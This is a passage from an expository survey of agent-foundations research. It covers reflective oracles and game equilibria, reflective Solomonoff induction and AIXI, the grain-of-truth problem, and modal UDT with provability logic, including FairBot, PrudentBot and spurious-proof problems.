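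Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general. In a game with any number of such agents, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. Games can also be used to construct reflective oracles. For any n queries whose machines call the oracle only about those same queries, at most B times each, there is an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium yields an oracle that is reflective on all n queries. One player stands for each query, and that player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. The other players are copies, which represent repeated calls, and opponents that keep the copies' odds correct by playing a variant of matching pennies against them.

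Classical game theory takes the list of players and the use of mixed strategies as given. Here each agent maximises expected utility in a world that contains other agents, and the mixing comes from the oracle. The agents play an equilibrium only because they all consult the same oracle. A game can have several equilibria, as when two drivers may both keep left or both keep right, and for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play, a choice that game theory often leaves open.

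These agents also use causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects, with everything else held fixed. Two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore both defect, since mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

The agents discussed so far know their environment, or at least have fixed beliefs about it. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of learning about an unknown environment. It predicts a sequence of bits by considering every program that might be producing them, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI uses such predictions to choose its actions. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, so Solomonoff induction needs something like a halting oracle, and its hypotheses then cannot include machines that have one. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*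 (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, July 2015 talk) called this exclusion a fundamental flaw, because the real world can contain other systems as powerful as the predictor.

To repair it, they use a slightly stronger definition that also covers machines that may never halt. The first condition stays the same, and the second now requires the oracle to answer 0 whenever M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. If M might run forever, the oracle can in effect assign the probability of that to 0 or 1 arbitrarily.

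A reflective oracle lets us replace any machine M with a machine N that halts with probability 1. N flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer about M at threshold 1/2. On tails, it moves the threshold to 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and repeats. N returns each bit at least as often as M does. Reflective Solomonoff induction draws a machine N at random, favouring short programs, and keeps it with probability equal to the chance that N would have produced the bits seen so far. It redraws until it keeps a machine, then outputs that machine's next bit.

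Fallenstein and colleagues state that this predictor converges to perfect predictions in any environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. One such environment outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, as anyone could do to a real forecaster. The solution is for the next bit to be 1 with probability 1/2. A reflective version of AIXI has hypotheses that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium. The talk ended with the limitation that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real systems that predict each other will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

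### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met the same circularity when they asked how players could learn to play an equilibrium. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best response to their prior beliefs about the others' strategies. If every player's prior gives a positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others really use, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

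Small examples are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains, for each time t, the strategy that cooperates until t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the version with no time limit. The best response to any beliefs about this class is in the class. But if one adds tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. Adding that response changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, so repeating the process may never produce a class that contains them all.

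*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the class of everything that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. This class includes all computable strategies. A weighted mixture of its members represents a Bayesian agent's beliefs, and both this mixture and the best response to it are also in the class. An agent can therefore give positive probability to opponents that are as powerful as itself and reason in the same way.

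They also show that a reflective oracle can be closer to computable than the original existence proof suggested. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program searches a tree of partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle covers the first k queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and the program runs each machine for k steps to check for violations. If no refinement passes, the program backtracks. Each level has finitely many options, and a reflective oracle is known to exist, so the search eventually settles at every level.

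A reflective oracle therefore cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute, to within 1/3, the limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine. The machine could then deterministically do the opposite, which the definition of a reflective oracle rules out.

Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth can still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. A Bayesian agent may believe that it will lose all future reward if it departs from its current policy, and so never test that belief. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Each could do better, but if their priors are dogmatic in this way, neither ever changes its policy.

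Thompson sampling avoids this problem. Instead of averaging over its hypotheses, an agent draws one at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to learn. The main theorem is that there are limit-computable agents that use this method and learn to respond almost optimally to each other. In any computable environment with several such agents, for every ε > 0, the probability that each plays within ε of its best response converges to 1. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The agents don't need to know at the start that they have opponents. But they learn only about situations that arise, so their planned responses to other situations may be bad.

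### What the later version corrects

Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They write that the 2016 paper had not fully correctly formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. It had focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer studied purely Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. The new paper explicitly constructs the class of strategies and a mixture that belongs to the class and gives weight to every member. It then proves that Bayesian players whose beliefs are given by this mixture come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. It also drops the requirement that all players know the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had wrongly treated as necessary.

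The paper also explains how this escapes an impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In their setting, payoffs vary by a small random real number, so two actions are almost never exactly equally good and rational players do not randomise. In matching pennies, the players must then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow such arbitrary variations. The oracle also allocates the probability that some machines never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value, as equilibrium play in matching pennies requires.

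Fallenstein and coauthors call the assumption that all players use the same oracle critical, and find it hard to see how one could justify it. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and they suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The choice of oracle matters a lot, because for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a machine compute it, and only some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

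### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts what it will observe but plans its own actions separately. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study how AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, focusing on a variant that predicts actions and observations as one sequence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a larger theory on the same idea. Each of their agents has beliefs about whole universes that include it. To give these beliefs a grain of truth, they extend the reflective-oracle construction, then offer a replacement.

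The replacement is an oracle for a single predictor, which they call the reflective universal inductor. A query asks whether this predictor gives the next bit b, after a history h, a probability greater than p. The predictor is a mixture over machines that can call the same oracle, so the circularity remains, and they prove that a consistent solution exists. The two constructions compare as follows:

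| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | Any machine that uses the oracle | One universal predictor |
| Machines that never halt | The oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Prior beliefs | Agents may have different priors | All agents share one prior |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | Approximate, over a finite horizon that may grow |

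The inductor is closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction and to AI systems that learn a predictive model. But the objection of Wyeth and colleagues still applies, because the inductor's agents still share an oracle and must now also share a prior. The horizon is finite because each machine must set a limit on its oracle calls before it makes any for its next bit.

The agents' planning horizon must keep growing for them to converge. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach its best response, even with a grain of truth. This disproves a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues had used reflective oracles to give it consistent beliefs about itself, but had left the conjecture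 open.

These agents also reach different equilibria from the 2015 agents. Each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent can expect the copy to choose as it does, and so prefer to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always contains some connection of this kind, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one whose agents have nothing in common. With enough planning, their agents converge to "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. These beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so convergence does not guarantee that two copies will cooperate.

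## Modal UDT: choosing actions by proof

An agent with a reflective oracle compares its actions by running a world program that takes the agent's action as an input. When the agent is part of the world, the program has no such input. If the agent and the world are both deterministic programs, and the agent will in fact take action b, it is unclear what "if the agent took action a" means. It supposes that a program returns something other than what it does return, which is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

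Causal decision theory evaluates an action by changing only the action and its effects, so it makes exact copies defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a mistake. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the agent defects whatever p is. The copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have gotten by both cooperating.

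UDT supposes instead that the algorithm returns a different output everywhere it runs. Representing the algorithm as a node in a graph of logical dependencies would require finding every instance of it in a description of the world and determining which other mathematical facts should change along with its output. Nobody knows how to do either. The second attempt in the paper uses proofs for both tasks. The agent looks for a proof of "if I take action a, the outcome is o", and any such proof already accounts for the agent's place in the world, however the agent is embedded there.

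### Provability logic

Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) is propositional logic with one extra symbol, □, which means "PA proves". Since ⊥ stands for a falsehood, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. As Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form, so one can reason about PA's proofs without handling their details.

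GL also has a fixed-point theorem. If a formula φ(p) mentions p only inside boxes, then there is a sentence ψ, not containing p, such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two such sentences are provably equivalent, and a program can compute one. For example, the sentence that is true exactly when PA refutes it is equivalent to □⊥. The theorem also covers several formulas that refer to one another, so an agent and its world can each appear in the other's definition.

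One can work out whether a sentence without variables is true by evaluating it at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At level 0, every statement counts as provable. At each higher level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at all the lower levels. The sentence's value eventually stops changing, and its final value is its actual truth value. PA proves the sentence if it is true at every level. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves the sentence if it is true from level n upwards. For example, □⊥ is true at level 0 and false at every higher level, so it is false, and PA+1 refutes it although PA does not.

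### Programs that read each other's source code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Fallenstein co-wrote, used this logic to study programs that play the game once and can read each other's code. Earlier writers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe from exploitation, but it defects against a version of itself with slightly different code.

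The paper's FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, as Vladimir Slepnev had found earlier. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A, and therefore □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A ∧ B. The argument works even if the two programs are written in different languages.

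FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if PA+1 also proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. This condition uses PA+1 because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, and PA cannot rule out such a proof without the added assumption that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it if PA is sound.

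Both are modal agents, meaning that their moves depend only on what can be proved about how their opponent plays against them and against simpler modal agents. The fixed-point theorem determines how any two modal agents play against each other. But Barasz and colleagues could not find a useful sense in which one modal agent is the best. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third one cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

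### The algorithm

Slepnev had described a proof-searching version of UDT in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on work with Vladimir Nesov. In 2014 Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, restated it in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. In the form that Fallenstein used, modal UDT works as follows:

1. Go through the possible outcomes from best to worst.
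2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", take the action and stop.
4. If the whole search finds nothing, take a default action.

The world may run the agent, but the agent only searches for proofs about the world, so its definition refers to the world only inside the provability operator, □. The fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the agent has a well-defined action in every such world.

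Newcomb's problem illustrates the algorithm. A predictor puts 1,000 in the first of two boxes, and puts 1,000,000 in the second if it predicts that the agent will take only the second box. The agent takes either the second box or both. In Slepnev's program, the predictor runs the agent, so its prediction is always right. The highest conceivable payoff is 1,001,000, for taking both boxes when both are full.

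The agent first looks for a proof that taking one box yields 1,001,000. In the world's code, taking one box yields 1,000,000, so such a proof would let PA prove that the agent does not take one box. But the agent would take one box on finding the proof, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists. The same reasoning rules out a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, because taking both yields 1,000 in the code. The agent then looks for a proof that an action yields 1,000,000, finds one for taking one box, and takes one box.

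As stated, the algorithm needs a halting oracle to establish that no proof exists. The level-by-level method needs no oracle for problems written in GL, and in February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares wrote a Haskell implementation. When someone later asked on a forum for an algorithm for functional decision theory, the family of theories that includes modal UDT, Jessica Taylor pointed to this program in her reply, in *algorithmic formalization of fdt*.

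### Spurious proofs and playing chicken

"If I take action a, the outcome is o" is true for every o if the agent does not take a. An agent that can prove it will not take a can therefore also prove absurd things about what a leads to. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can go wrong for an agent that looks for a proof about each action and then picks the action with the higher payoff. The agent has to choose between 5 and 10:

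1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then PA proves that it does not take the 10, and so also proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".
3. If the agent finds this proof before the sensible one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
4. PA can follow this reasoning if it knows the agent's search order. It therefore proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does.

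Nesov's remedy was a rule called playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action. If PA is sound, no such proof exists and the rule is never triggered, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking the action, which would make the proved statement false. This eliminates spurious proofs of this kind.

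Benson-Tilsen proves that for simple agents with a known search order, the only strategy that guarantees the best payoff is to check the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as playing chicken, and modal UDT already does it. If PA proved that the agent would not take a, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome, and the search would stop at the best outcome. The agent therefore either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying, since the agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

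### When modal UDT is optimal

No agent can do well against a world that punishes it for its source code. Fallenstein therefore looked at extensional problems, in which only the action matters. Write P(a) for the outcome that the problem P gives to an agent with action a. P is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

that is, any two agents that act alike get the same outcome.

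Even among these problems, no decision theory always does best. A forum user called drnickbone had argued this informally, and Fallenstein proved it in November 2014. For any modal decision theory T, the fixed-point theorem can be used to build a problem that refers to T's own action on that problem. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it acts as T does, and the best outcome otherwise. T therefore necessarily does worse than an agent that always takes some other action. The problem is provably extensional because it only compares the agent's action with T's.

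One reader of the argument replied that the winning agent is no wiser than T and merely knows something that T has had no time to work out. Fallenstein's theorem makes a similar idea precise. For every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get on that problem. Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had first proved a version for proofs of limited length. The argument for the modal version is short:

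1. Because P is extensional, each action i leads to one outcome f(i), whoever takes it. Let φ state the whole list of these outcomes.
2. Let i* be the first action that leads to the best achievable outcome. From φ and extensionality, PA + φ proves "if I take i*, I get f(i*)". The search stops there at the latest.
3. If it stops earlier, the agent takes the action that the proof is about. PA + φ is sound, so the agent gets the outcome it has proved, which is at least as good as f(i*).

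This is a weak guarantee, since φ simply states what each action leads to. Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Let T be any modal decision theory, P any provably extensional problem and φ any true sentence. PA + φ need only prove which action T takes on P and which outcome it gets for modal UDT using PA + φ to do at least as well as T on P. By extensionality, PA + φ also proves that modal UDT would get T's outcome by taking T's action. So the search stops at that action-outcome pair or at an earlier one, which is no worse.

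Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that φ need not be tailored to the problem. The truth value of every modal sentence without variables stops changing at some level n, so PA+n either proves or refutes the sentence. For every provably extensional problem, there is therefore an n such that modal UDT gets the best achievable outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+n or any later theory in the sequence. The result also holds for the version that plays chicken explicitly. Modal UDT that uses PA still fails on the problem built to defeat it. A version with a high enough n succeeds on that problem but fails on another one built to defeat that version.

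### Worlds that predict by proof

These theorems cover worlds that respond to what the agent does, but not worlds that respond to proofs about the agent. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two very simple worlds of the second kind. One gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and the other if PA proves that it takes action b. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first world, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. At level 0 every box is true, so a decision theory takes the same action in every world. PA could prove that it takes a in one world and b in the other only if it took both actions at level 0, which is impossible.

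Fallenstein and Soares used their program to examine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. Modal UDT ends up taking its default action. They had earlier reached a different answer on a whiteboard, and the program led them to the mistake. If the agent considers taking one box first, the levels come out as follows:

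| Level | The agent takes | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes | full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | one box | empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | the default | empty | 0 or 1,000 |

By level 4, each action has led to two different payoffs at lower levels, so the agent cannot prove which payoff either action leads to. The second box is empty even if the default is to take one box, because PA cannot prove that the agent will take only one. An agent that takes one box without reasoning gets 1,000,000.

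In another of Fallenstein's examples, the agent finds proofs about both actions and is still misled. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0, where everything counts as provable, including that it does not take action 1. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and modal UDT takes action 2. Searching for proofs in a stronger theory avoids this problem, but one can construct a similar problem for each stronger theory.

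This failure matters more to Fallenstein than the problems built to defeat a given theory. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein notes that the optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents, whereas the real question is whether the same agent could have done better by acting differently. Fallenstein proposes that action i leads to outcome j if PA proves that i implies j and does not prove that the agent avoids i. By this standard, an agent facing the problem built to defeat it makes no mistake, because it would get the second-best outcome whatever it did. But in the example with the misleading proof, the standard gives the definite but seemingly wrong answer that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

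These difficulties remain even with a much stronger predictor, such as PA+100, which one might expect to predict an agent that makes only a handful of proof searches. Suppose that action b always pays 5, and that action a pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes b, and 0 otherwise. Up to level 100, everything counts as provable in PA+100, so a pays 10 there and the agent takes it. The agent actually chooses b, but this choice appears only at higher levels, and PA+100 cannot prove it because the agent takes a at level 100. If a instead pays 0 when PA+100 proves that the agent takes b, and 10 otherwise, PA+100 does predict that the agent takes b. The agent then gets 5, while one that always takes a gets 10. Both results hold even for "escalating" modal UDT, which uses a stronger theory for each successive search.

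Soares and Fallenstein are cautious about using proofs to handle counterpossibles. They accept that the method needs a halting oracle, because they want to define a good decision, not write a practical program. They are more troubled that the method can go wrong when it judges an agent other than itself. Suppose an agent always picks Low, the worst of three options, and we ask which option it should have picked. PA proves that the agent does not pick Medium, so it also proves that if the agent picks Medium, it gets the best outcome. If the search considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

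The method also does not extend easily to worlds that involve chance. There, the agent would have to compute expected utility on the assumption that it takes a, which has probability zero if it will not take a. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right reading of "if I did a", and say that a satisfactory general account of counterpossibles may not exist.
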